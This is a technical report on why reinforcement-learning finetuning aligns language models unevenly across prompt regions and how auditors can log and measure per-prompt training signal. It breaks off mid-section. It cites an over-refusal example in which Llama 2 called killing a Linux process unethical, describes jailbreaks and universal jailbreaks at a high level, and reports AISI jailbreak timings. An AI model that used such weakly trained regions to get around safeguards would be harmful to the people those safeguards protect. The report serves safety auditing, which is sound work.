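# Uneven alignment after reinforcement learning finetuning: how to trace it, measure it and reduce it

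## What RL finetuning optimizes, and the claim that it aligns models unevenly

Reinforcement learning (RL) finetuning is a late stage in training a large language model. The developer samples answers from a model that already writes fluent text, scores them, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use this method to improve a model's mathematics and programming. They also use it for alignment, which means making the model meet its developer's standards for behaviour, such as following reasonable requests, giving accurate information, and declining to help with serious harm.

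RL finetuning adjusts the model more strongly on some prompts (the text a user sends) than on others. Training gets a useful signal when the sampled answers to a prompt differ widely in score, and almost none when they all score nearly the same. This suggests the hypothesis that a model will behave well where the signal was strong and badly elsewhere, which this report calls patchy alignment. Some parts of the hypothesis have good evidence and others have little, and a model can also be safe on one topic and unsafe on another for different reasons.

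### The training pipeline

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer trains a neural network on a very large collection of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the opening of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the model produced the right name and then continued with state governors, gambling law and calendar notes. Pretraining favours any plausible continuation, so a base model has no particular disposition to refuse a dangerous one, as Millière (2023) points out in *The Alignment Problem in Context*.

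In the next stage, supervised finetuning, the developer collects prompts paired with good answers written by people or other models, and continues next-token training on the answers. The loss for a prompt $x$ with demonstrated answer $y$ is $-\ln p(y \mid x)$, which is small when the model gives that answer a high probability. This stage teaches the model the question-and-answer format and some basic skills. It also pushes the model towards the demonstrated answer even if the model would never have produced it unaided, whereas RL can only reinforce answers that the model produces when sampled.

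The third step builds a reward model. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and a second network learns to give each answer a single number that agrees with their choices. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, ties the numbers to the choices like this:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

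The left side is the probability that a person prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$, and $r$ is the score. If the two scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and if $y_w$ scores 2 points higher, it is about 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change it. The comparisons therefore don't set a common zero across prompts, and an auditor can't assume that a score of 3 on a fraud request and a score of 3 on a medical question mean equally good behaviour.

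In the RL stage that follows, the training program draws a batch of prompts, samples answers from the current model, has the reward model score each whole answer, and changes the parameters to make higher-scoring answers more likely. A KL penalty (after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) keeps the model close to a frozen copy of its starting point. This is needed because the reward model only approximates what people want. With too much optimization, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse.

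InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set this pattern, needed surprisingly little data. Lambert estimates roughly 10,000 demonstrations, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for RL. Training recipes have since grown. When a program can check answers, as in mathematics, developers often use that check instead of a reward model, and many have then dropped the KL penalty because such a reward is harder to game. Several recent developers train separate specialists, each with its own supervised finetuning and RL, and then distil them into one final model. The final model samples its own answers and learns from the specialists' guidance on them. Lambert counts nine specialists behind Kimi K3 and more than ten behind Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. In such a model, the effect of RL on a fraud prompt may come through a specialist, and the logs of the final training stage alone will not show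 how much signal the prompt received.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is the main alternative. It drops both the separate reward model and the sampling, and trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

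where $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the pairs, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen starting model and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss ties one to the other. The loss falls as the better answer gains probability, relative to the starting model, faster than the worse one does. Under mild assumptions DPO and RL with a KL penalty have the same ideal solution, as Im and Li (2024), in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, note in setting up their analysis. They can still reach different places in practice, because DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs and RL from whatever the current model happens to write.

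### An objective averaged over prompts

Lambert and *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) give essentially the same formula for the RL stage. Training looks for the parameters that maximize

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

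with these symbols:

- $\theta$: the model's parameters, the numbers that training changes.
- $x \sim \mathcal{D}$: a prompt drawn from the training distribution $\mathcal{D}$.
- $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$: the probabilities that the current model gives to all possible answers to $x$, and $y$ is one answer sampled from them.
- $r(x,y)$: the reward for that answer.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$: the frozen reference model, usually the one that came out of supervised finetuning.
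- $\mathrm{KL}(\cdot\|\cdot)$: the average, over the current model's own answers, of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. It is zero when the two models give identical probabilities.
- $\beta$: the weight of the penalty. A larger $\beta$ holds the model closer to its start.

The outer $\mathbb{E}$ averages over prompts, so models that behave very differently on individual prompts can have the same average reward. Suppose the reward is 1 for an acceptable answer and 0 otherwise, and ignore the penalty. A model that answers acceptably 90% of the time on every prompt has an average reward of 0.9. A model that always answers acceptably on nine tenths of the prompts and never on the remaining tenth has the same average, so the training curve is the same for both. Prompts also count in proportion to how often they occur in $\mathcal{D}$, so a model can fail badly on a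 rare kind of request while barely lowering $J$.

It would be wrong to conclude that averaging alone causes patchy alignment. The objective has a known ideal solution, which Lambert derives, and it holds for each prompt separately:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. A model flexible enough to reach this solution would not trade off one prompt against another. With a reward of 0 or 1, the odds of an acceptable answer rise by the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}$, on every prompt.

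Even so, the same factor leads to different success rates on different prompts. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 22,000. If the starting model gives an acceptable answer one time in a hundred, the ideal solution does so more than 99% of the time. If the starting model does so one time in a million, the ideal solution reaches only about 2%. So the KL penalty can leave some prompts with mostly unacceptable answers even after perfect optimization. Real training also stops well short of the ideal, because it runs for a limited number of steps and uses one set of parameters for all prompts. Most of the argument about uneven training concerns what happens before the model reaches the ideal solution.

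### Refusals, jailbreaks and how to count them

Developers normally want a model to refuse requests that would help someone do serious harm. Over-refusal is declining a harmless request, and early chat models did it a lot. Lambert recalls that when Meta released its Llama 2 chat models in 2023, a common test was to ask how to "kill" a Linux process, an everyday computing task. One reply was that harming processes or any other living being is unethical.

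A jailbreak is a prompt worded so that a safety-trained model does what its training taught it to refuse. Some jailbreaks work for a single request. A universal jailbreak, in the usage of UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, overrides safeguards across a range of harmful request categories. (AISI is the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests leading models.)

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that draw a harmful answer, so 30 harmful answers in 200 attempts is a rate of 15%. It depends on which attacks the tester tried, who or what judged the answers, and what counts as an attempt. If a single try succeeds 5% of the time and tries are independent, an attacker who can try twenty times has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. The rate also needs to be reported with a measure of over-refusal, because a model that refuses every request would score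 0% but be useless.

A tester also has to know whether they are testing the model or a whole product. Lambert cautions against blaming over-refusal on training alone, because it also reflects the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, which precede the user's text) and because many products add filters that screen requests and answers. A filter built to catch one kind of request can make a product's safety very uneven even if the model itself is evenly aligned.

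### The claim in four links

Im and Li raised an early version of this worry in their study of DPO. They warned that it tends to favour behaviours whose preferred and rejected examples are easy to tell apart, and may neglect crucial ones that are harder to distinguish. Four things must be true before we can conclude from this kind of worry that RL has left a particular model unsafe in particular areas. Any one of them could be false even if the others are true.

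1. Some prompts get far less training signal than others. This is the best-supported link. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that a prompt's expected update is close to zero whenever the rewards of the model's answers to it barely differ, however poor those rewards are on average. Adam, the standard optimizer, does not repair this. It rescales the combined update from a whole batch, and the quiet prompts still contribute next to nothing.

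2. Those prompts improve less. In three of the seven datasets of GRUE, a benchmark of text-generation tasks, Razin and colleagues found many inputs on which the pretrained model's answers were all about equally poor. RL had little effect on the rewards for these inputs, while supervised finetuning did better. The models were GPT-2 and T5-base, small even in 2023, and the tasks were things like answering questions about stories and describing tables. Nothing in the proof is specific to those tasks, but the size of the effect on safety behaviour in a large modern model is a separate empirical question.

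3. Carry-over from other prompts does not close the gap. All prompts share the same parameters, so a model might learn to refuse fraud requests in Swahili from training on fraud requests in English, with no signal from the Swahili prompts at all. Results go both ways. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported in May 2026 that training on dilemmas similar to a test improved the test score and not a separate set of audits, whereas documents about the model's constitution (a statement of how it should behave) and stories of AIs acting well did help more broadly.

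4. The remaining gap shows as failures in particular categories or wordings. Uneven safety as such is easy to find. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's testing, describes one model that took his team about five hours to jailbreak for a narrow class of biological misuse requests and about ten minutes for other harms. What such a comparison cannot show is that the weak categories are the ones that received little signal.

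The links also need a condition, because low signal is harmless where the model already behaves well. If a model gives sixteen sampled answers to a fraud request and all are proper refusals, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the prompt, but it has nothing left to learn there. The rewards are also equal if all sixteen answers help with the fraud, and then the lack of signal is a serious problem. Lambert describes the same two extremes in training on mathematics, where a problem that the model always or never solves gives no gradient. Many developers there filter out such problems beforehand and keep those that the starting model solves, say, 20 to 80% of the time. This saves computation, but it removes the problems the model never solves as well as those it always solves.

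Anyone looking for uneven alignment therefore has to record both the quality of the answers and the differences in their rewards throughout training. The answers to a prompt may receive similar rewards at the end of training because the model learned the prompt early, or because it never produced a good answer and the rewards were similar from the start. Reward differences measured only at the end can't distinguish these two cases.

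### Four rival explanations

If a model fails in one prompt region (a set of prompts alike in topic, language, format or setting), weak signal is one of at least five possible causes. These causes need different fixes. For example, more sampling on the same prompts may help if the good answer is merely rare, but it will make the failure worse if the reward is higher for the wrong answer.

- The prompts were missing from training: Millière attributes part of the success of jailbreaks to wordings that place a harmful request outside the range of the prompts developers chose for finetuning.
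- The reward was wrong there: the reward model, or the people whose comparisons it learned from, gave high scores to bad answers, so that the signal was strong and pointed the wrong way.
- Another objective won: training had made the model both helpful and harmless, the prompt set the two against each other, and helpfulness prevailed.
- The developer spent less effort there: Davies puts the gap between five hours and ten minutes down to companies' dedicated investment in a few kinds of misuse, which can mean extra training but also separate classifiers around the model.

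## Calculating how much training signal each prompt receives

Weak training signal is easier to measure than the other possible causes of uneven alignment. The size of an RL update depends on the rewards of the sampled answers and on how the training algorithm uses them, so anyone who has the model, the prompts and the reward function can calculate it. The result measures how strongly a prompt affects the model at one point in training, but a large update can still move the model in the wrong direction.

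### Why equal rewards produce no update

Let $V(x)$ be the average reward of the model's answers to prompt $x$. Training raises it by following the gradient, the direction in which $V(x)$ rises fastest as the parameters change. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* derives this gradient from a standard identity: the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. The result is

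$$\nabla V(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,u(y)\,\big], \qquad u(y) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $u(y)$ is the change in the parameters that makes answer $y$ more likely. The probabilities of all answers add up to one, so they cannot all rise together, and the average of $u(y)$ over the model's own answers is exactly zero. Subtracting the average reward therefore leaves the gradient unchanged:

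$$\nabla V(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,(r(x,y) - V(x))\,u(y)\,\big]$$

The difference $r(x,y) - V(x)$ is the answer's advantage. If all answers to a prompt receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and so is the gradient.

Razin and colleagues extend this to answers with nearly equal rewards. Their Theorem 1 holds for rewards between −1 and 1:

$$\|\nabla V(x)\| \;\le\; 6\,L\,\gamma(x)\cdot \mathrm{STD}(x)^{2/3}$$

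$\mathrm{STD}(x)$ is the reward standard deviation, $L$ is the length of the answer in tokens, and $\gamma(x)$ measures how sensitive the model's next-token outputs on this prompt are to a change in the parameters. The proof splits the answers into two groups using a cutoff $c$. Answers with rewards within $c$ of the average have small advantages, and together they add at most $2L\gamma c$ to the gradient. Answers further from the average could each have a large effect, but Chebyshev's inequality limits their total probability to $\mathrm{STD}^2/c^2$, so they add at most $4L\gamma\,\mathrm{STD}^2/c^2$. Setting $c = \mathrm{STD}^{2/3}$ makes both parts proportional to $\mathrm{STD}^{2/3}$, and they sum to $6L\gamma\,\mathrm{STD}^{2/3}$.

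The bound does not depend on the average reward. If the standard deviation falls a hundredfold, the bound falls about 22-fold. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), a study of RL for language models that act over several turns, uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to derive a bound proportional to the standard deviation, which therefore falls the full hundredfold. Both bounds are upper limits, so a large standard deviation permits a large update but does not guarantee one. Razin and colleagues prove a corresponding result for PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), long the usual algorithm for RL from human feedback. PPO limits how far each round of training can move the model.

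Adam rescales the combined update of a batch, so it leaves the imbalance between prompts largely in place. Because it scales each parameter separately, a prompt with a weak training signal could have its small updates enlarged relative to those of other prompts, but only on parameters that no other prompt changes, and prompts to a language model change nearly all the same parameters. Raising the learning rate doesn't correct the imbalance either, because it also scales the combined update.

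Supervised finetuning avoids this problem because it trains on the good answer even when the model rarely produces it. Razin and colleagues show this for a simple model that picks one of several labels, with reward 1 for the right label and −1 for the others. Let $p$ be the probability of the right label. The model's raw score for that label rises at a rate proportional to $2p(1-p)$ under RL and $1-p$ under supervised finetuning. At $p = 0.001$ these are about 0.002 and 0.999, so the score rises 500 times faster under supervised finetuning.

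In the same setting, Razin and colleagues also prove that the time a model takes to rank the right label first grows at least as fast as $1/\mathrm{STD}^2$ under RL, and at most as fast as $\ln(1/\mathrm{STD})$ under supervised finetuning. Going from $p = 0.05$ to $p = 0.001$ multiplies the RL expression by about 48 and the supervised finetuning expression by about 3. The proof assumes a linear model with inputs that do not overlap, so training on one input can't help with another. This assumption doesn't hold for language models, so the theorem doesn't establish how long a neglected prompt stays neglected in practice.

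### Experiments on small models

The three affected GRUE datasets were NarrativeQA (the questions about stories), ToTTo (the table descriptions) and CommonGen, another text-generation task. T5-base, the model for all three, often continued the input text instead of doing the task, so its answers were about equally bad. IMDB, a dataset of film reviews, served as a contrast because nearly all its inputs had either varied or high rewards. The average training rewards that Razin and colleagues report are below. The datasets use different scoring methods, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

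| Dataset | Pretrained model | After RL | After supervised finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.493 |
| ToTTo | 0.024 | 0.098 | 0.305 |
| CommonGen | 0.130 | 0.163 | 0.224 |
| IMDB | 0.831 | 0.890 | 0.880 |

The pattern also holds for individual inputs. On NarrativeQA, the correlation between an input's initial reward standard deviation and the change in its average reward was 0.48 under RL and 0.05 under supervised finetuning. On IMDB, it was 0.72 under both methods, because most inputs with little reward variation already had high rewards and neither method changed them much.

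Poor sampling could also explain these correlations. With so many possible texts, RL may not sample good answers often enough to estimate the gradient well. Razin and colleagues removed this difficulty by using three classification tasks, two on images and one on sentence pairs, with few enough labels to compute the gradient exactly. They first trained each model to spread its probability over several labels per example, then finetuned it towards a single label. For a tenth of the examples, the new label was outside the earlier set, so almost everything the model produced earned −1. RL failed to reach a high reward on these examples in 5,000 passes through the data, but easily did so on the rest. Supervised finetuning quickly learned both. Raising the reward for wrong labels from −1 to 0.5 made no difference, which confirms that RL failed because the rewards varied too little, not because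 their average was low.

The usual ways of making RL explore more or learn faster did not help on NarrativeQA. Learning rates 10 to 1,000 times higher, more random sampling and a bonus for varied output each left the training reward below the 0.101 of ordinary RL. Supervised finetuning followed by RL reached 0.537. On some datasets, including NarrativeQA, demonstrations for just 1% of the inputs let RL reach 96% of its reward after a full supervised stage. That run used 40% of the usual supervised steps.

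None of these rewards came from a model of human preferences, so the table can't be used to predict results for safety prompts. Modern pipelines already apply the remedy, supervised finetuning before RL, so the prompts most likely to lack signal are those the demonstrations did not cover. An auditor who has the demonstration data can start by looking for these gaps, for instance by checking whether the data contains any refusals in Swahili or any refusals to misuse a tool.

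### The size of a GRPO update

The theorem gives a limit, but an exact expression exists for GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards. DeepSeek introduced GRPO for mathematical reasoning in 2024. GRPO samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt and gives answer $i$ the advantage $(R_i - \mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$.

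Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out what this does when $k$ of the $G$ answers earn 1 and the others earn 0. The mean is $k/G$ and the standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

Each right answer then has advantage $(G-k)/(G\sigma)$ and each wrong one $-k/(G\sigma)$. Let $\bar u_+$ be the average of $u(y)$ over the right answers and $\bar u_-$ the average over the wrong ones. The update is the average over the group of advantage times $u(y)$:

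$$g = \frac{1}{G}\left[k\cdot\frac{G-k}{G\sigma}\,\bar u_+ \;-\; (G-k)\cdot\frac{k}{G\sigma}\,\bar u_-\right] = \frac{k(G-k)}{G^2\sigma}\,(\bar u_+ - \bar u_-) = \sigma\,(\bar u_+ - \bar u_-)$$

The last step uses $k(G-k)/G^2 = \sigma^2$. The update points from the wrong answers towards the right ones, scaled by $\sigma$. This factor is largest when half the answers are right, and zero when all are right or all are wrong, in which case the group provides no training signal.

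Bay and Yearick describe $\sigma$ as exactly the size of the update. That is true in their simplified model with one parameter per prompt, where $\bar u_+ - \bar u_-$ has length one. In a language model, this length varies between prompts, for example with how much the right answers differ from the wrong ones. An auditor can calculate $\sigma$ from the rewards alone, but also needs to measure some gradients to compare update sizes between regions.

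Two popular variants of GRPO change what happens to $\sigma$. Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") subtracts the mean but skips the division, so its multiplier is $\sigma^2$. DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization) keeps the division, discards silent groups and samples other prompts until the batch is full. With groups of eight, the multipliers are:

| Method | 4 of 8 right | 1 of 8 right | 0 or 8 of 8 right |
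|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0 |
| DAPO | 0.50 | 0.33 | group replaced |

DAPO replaces groups that provide no training signal, so the batch contains only prompts the model can learn from. The model still learns nothing from the dropped prompts, and DAPO will keep dropping any prompt that the model never answers acceptably.

The table shows that very easy and very hard prompts get the smallest updates under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Liu and colleagues, who proposed Dr. GRPO in 2025, found that dividing by $\sigma$ gives these prompts too much weight compared with medium ones, which they called a question-level difficulty bias. GRPO favours these prompts only by comparison with Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by $\sigma$. A group with one right answer in eight gets 66% of the multiplier of an evenly split group under GRPO, and 44% under Dr. GRPO.

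Bay and Yearick show that, for very large groups, Dr. GRPO maximizes the average of $p$ over prompts, and GRPO maximizes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. The slope of the GRPO function is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2 at $p = 0.5$ and about 4.6 at $p = 0.05$. An extra percentage point of success therefore raises GRPO's objective more than twice as much on the harder prompt, where $p = 0.05$. But the success rate responds to training in proportion to $p(1-p)$, so it changes more slowly on that prompt. Multiplying the two factors gives an update proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which still shrinks towards zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1.

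The choice of variant can matter for the prompts that start out worst. Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 prompts, each with its own single parameter. After 150 steps, average success on the hardest quarter was 0.99 with GRPO and 0.88 with Dr. GRPO. DAPO was fastest but had to sample 3.5 times as many groups. The choice seems to matter less in a real language model. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) trained OLMo-2, an open model with a billion parameters, on grade-school mathematics with four variants of the algorithm. Average accuracy ranged from 0.497 to 0.537. Dr. GRPO did best, but its lead was about as large as the difference between two runs of one method. Hou reports overall accuracy, though, which could hide a difference confined to the hardest problems.

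### How common silent groups are

If each answer is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, a group is silent with probability

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

Bay and Yearick apply this formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems that records how often Llama-3.1-8B solved each one in 64 attempts. With groups of eight, 44% of groups would provide no training signal. This share falls slowly as groups get larger, to 32% for groups of 16 and 17% for groups of 64. Drawing groups of eight directly from the recorded attempts, without assuming independence, gives 43%.

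About 4% of the problems had no correct attempts and 7.2% had only correct ones. Bay and Yearick count these 11.2% as giving no training signal at any group size, which the data don't establish. A problem that the model solves once in a thousand attempts has a 94% chance of showing no success in 64, but a large enough group would eventually include a success.

How much this unevenness costs a prompt depends on its starting point. Take three prompts on which the model gives an acceptable answer half the time, one time in twenty and one time in a thousand, with groups of eight:

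| Chance of an acceptable answer | Silent groups | Average GRPO multiplier | Average Dr. GRPO multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.464 | 0.219 |
| 0.05 | 66% | 0.117 | 0.042 |
| 0.001 | 99.2% | 0.0026 | 0.0009 |

GRPO's average push on the first prompt is about 4 times its push on the second and 176 times its push on the third. The large-group formula gives only 16 for this last ratio. GRPO gives hard prompts extra weight only when a group includes one of their rare successes, and a group of eight usually includes none. Under Dr. GRPO the ratio is about 250, so at this group size both methods give the third prompt almost equally little training signal relative to the first.

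The third prompt rarely gets a signal, but the signal is large when it does. About one group in 125 contains an acceptable answer, and that group has a multiplier of 0.33, two thirds of the maximum. If the prompt is drawn ten times during training and its success rate stays the same, it has about an 8% chance of getting any update of its own. In a region full of such prompts, which ones get their own updates is therefore largely random.

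Hou observed both effects. OLMo-2 solved 0.08% of the mathematics problems when given only written instructions about the answer format. At that rate, 99.4% of groups of eight contain no correct answer, and only about 40 of 6,400 groups yield any signal. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the success rate on the same problems to 18.3%, at which 80% of groups would carry signal. The wording around a request can therefore move it from almost no signal to plenty. Hou also trained the model on the bare questions, where its starting success rate was 0.23%. Two runs that differed only in their random seed reached 8.9% and 1.3% accuracy.

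For safety training, this means that the amount of signal in a region varies with the sampling settings. A fraud request may have a refusal rate near zero under one system prompt and near 50% under another. An auditor therefore has to reproduce the developer's settings.

### When nearly equal rewards produce noise

A silent group, in which all rewards are equal, does no harm to other prompts through the reward part of the update. Nearly equal rewards can be worse, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If a reward model scores eight similar refusals between 2.00 and 2.02, the resulting advantages are as large as if the scores had ranged from −5 to 5. If the small differences are noise in the reward model, GRPO trains on that noise as strongly as it would on real differences in quality. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so its update for this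 group would be tiny. Implementations of GRPO often add a small constant to the denominator, but this protects only against differences smaller than that constant.

The KL penalty also affects the update each prompt produces. Wang and colleagues trained models on tasks such as box-pushing puzzles, mathematics and web shopping, and sorted the prompts into six groups by reward variance. They measured the gradient from the rewards separately from the gradient from the regularization terms (the KL penalty and a bonus for varied output). The reward gradient grew steadily with the variance, while the regularization gradient was the same in all six groups. Regularization therefore dominated the update in the lowest-variance group, where the small remaining reward gradient carried almost no useful information.

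They then tested the consequence by training four models on the puzzles, each using a different quarter of the prompts, ranked by reward variance. The two models trained on the higher-variance quarters solved 21.1% and 19.5% of the puzzles, compared with 10.7% and 11.0% for the other two. This supports using reward variance to find prompts that teach the model little, at least for tasks like these. None of the experiments involved safety behaviour.

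High variance can also be misleading. When Wang and colleagues made a navigation game almost entirely random, selecting high-variance prompts lost its advantage because the variance now came from the game rather than the model's choices. An unreliable judge has a similar effect. If the judge gets one verdict in ten wrong, about 57% of the groups of eight for the prompt with one acceptable answer in a thousand will contain both verdicts, though fewer than 1% will contain an acceptable answer. The log would then show plenty of training signal, almost all of it false. Hou found that wrong verdicts at this rate barely reduced the gains from RL overall, with two runs achieving 91% and 106% of the normal gain, but that model started from a success rate of 18.3%, where real successes are common enough to outweigh the errors.

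### The ideal solution is uneven as well

Longer training would not necessarily remove the differences, since the ideal solution under a KL penalty also depends on where each prompt starts. A short proof of its formula appears in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026). Fix one prompt and choose the probabilities $\pi(y)$ that maximize

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \qquad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_y \pi(y) = 1$$

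With a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint, setting the derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$ to zero gives

$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

so $\pi(y)$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to the Boltzmann distribution in physics and to work on control theory from 2005 and 2007.

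With a KL weight of 0.2, the odds of an acceptable answer rise by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148, and the three example prompts reach success rates of 99.3%, 88.7% and 12.9%. A model trained perfectly on this objective would still fail on the third prompt about 87% of the time.

The result depends heavily on the KL weight. At a weight of 0.1, the third prompt would reach 95.7%, and without any penalty the ideal model would succeed on every prompt where success is possible. Many developers no longer use the penalty, so this source of unevenness doesn't affect their models.

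GRPO also has a different ideal solution from the plain objective, since dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the rewards on hard prompts. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derives it for rewards of 0 and 1. Each round of training multiplies the starting model's odds by

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p(1-p)+\varepsilon}}\right)$$

where $p$ is the success probability after the previous round and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Since $p(1-p)$ is never more than a quarter, the factor is at least about $e^{2/\beta}$. With a KL weight of 0.2 this is about 22,000, enough to bring the third prompt to at least 95.7%.

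In theory, GRPO closes most of the gap. But Mroueh's derivation assumes that training uses each prompt's true success probability and finds the best model in every round. If a training program samples eight answers to the third prompt, all eight will fail 99.2% of the time. The rewards then contribute nothing, and only the KL penalty acts on the prompt, pulling the model back towards its starting behaviour. The 12.9% and 95.7% figures both describe ideal solutions, and training with small groups may not reach either.

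### What the calculation leaves out

Safety rewards are often graded. A judge may rate a refusal from 1 to 10, or a reward model may give any number. Razin and colleagues' theorem covers graded rewards, but Bay and Yearick's exact formula doesn't. With a graded reward, an auditor can still set a threshold for acceptable answers and calculate $p$, but they also need to record the standard deviation of the raw scores, because $p$ alone may not show how strong the signal is. Eight harmful answers of varying politeness may all fall below the threshold and still produce a strong update towards polite harmful answers. Conversely, if a reward model scores good and bad answers almost alike, the signal is weak even when $p$ is near a half.

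The signal calculated for a prompt also leaves out carry-over and interference from other prompts, which can matter at least as much. A region with no signal is a place to look for failures, but only a behavioural test can show whether the model fails there.

The formulas also describe the first step after sampling. Bay and Yearick omit the KL penalty and clipping, which GRPO and PPO use to limit how far an answer's probability may move before the next round of sampling. The penalty and clipping can both change the balance between regions over a long run.

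### Logging signal by prompt region

A developer can record all of the following during training. An outside auditor with access to the checkpoint from just before RL can do the first four steps, using their own judge if the developer's reward is unavailable.

1. Define the regions before looking at any results. Label every training prompt by topic, language, format and setting, and keep a few hundred prompts per region out of training as probes.

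2. Sample at least 64 answers to each probe from the starting checkpoint, with the same system prompt, temperature and length limit as in training. Save the raw rewards, before any normalization. If none of 64 answers is acceptable, the success probability is below about 4.6% with 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 answers, so reserve that effort for the regions that matter most.

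3. Calculate the expected share of silent groups for each prompt, and only then average over the region. Averaging the success rates first gives an answer that is too low. If half the prompts in a region never succeed and the rest succeed 36.6% of the time, the average rate is 18.3%, which suggests that 20% of groups of eight are silent. The true figure is 51%. In the runs that Hou started from an 18.3% success rate, 72% and 44% of the first batch carried signal, both less than the 80% calculated from the average.

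4. Count silent groups with only acceptable answers separately from those with only unacceptable ones. A region where 90% of groups are of the second kind is the most urgent case in the log.

5. During training, record the region, the raw rewards and $\sigma$ for every group, including the groups that a filter discards. For right-or-wrong rewards, add up $\sigma$ by region under GRPO or DAPO, and $\sigma^2$ under Dr. GRPO. Count discarded groups as zero, and divide by the number of groups drawn from the region. This gives the average signal per attempt, which a log of the surviving groups alone would overstate.

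6. Measure real gradients on a few dozen prompts per region every few hundred steps, before Adam rescales them, with the reward term and the KL term separate. This catches regions where $\sigma$ looks healthy but the right and wrong answers hardly differ, and regions where the penalty outweighs the reward. As a summary of unevenness between prompts, Wang and colleagues divide the standard deviation of the prompts' reward variances by their mean. The ratio was above 1 in two settings where dropping low-variance prompts helped and 0.33 in one where it hurt, which is too few cases to set a threshold.

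7. Check the judge in each region. Have it score some answers twice, and have people score the same answers. If its two scores for one answer differ as much as its scores for different answers, most of the recorded variation is noise.

8. Repeat the probe sampling at regular checkpoints and save the answers along with the rewards. The order in which regions leave the all-unacceptable state, and the step at which each one does, can then be compared with the signal that the region had received by that point.

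## Following which behaviours are learned first

Regions with more training signal in the log should improve sooner. To check this prediction, an auditor has to follow each behaviour through the run. The actual order can differ because it also depends on how the model represents the prompts internally and on what else it is learning at the same time.

### Preference distinguishability

Im and Li used Anthropic's Persona dataset to study the order in which models learn behaviours under DPO. For each persona, such as agreeableness or a belief in Buddhism, the dataset has 500 statements that fit and 500 that don't. The prompt asks the model whether it would say a given statement. DPO then trains the model to answer Yes to the statements that fit and No to the others.

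The model turns the prompt into a vector, its final hidden state, and the last layer converts this vector into a score for every possible next token. Let $\mu_+$ be the average vector for statements that should get a Yes, and $\mu_-$ the average for those that should get a No. Preference distinguishability is the distance between these averages, $\|\mu_+ - \mu_-\|$.

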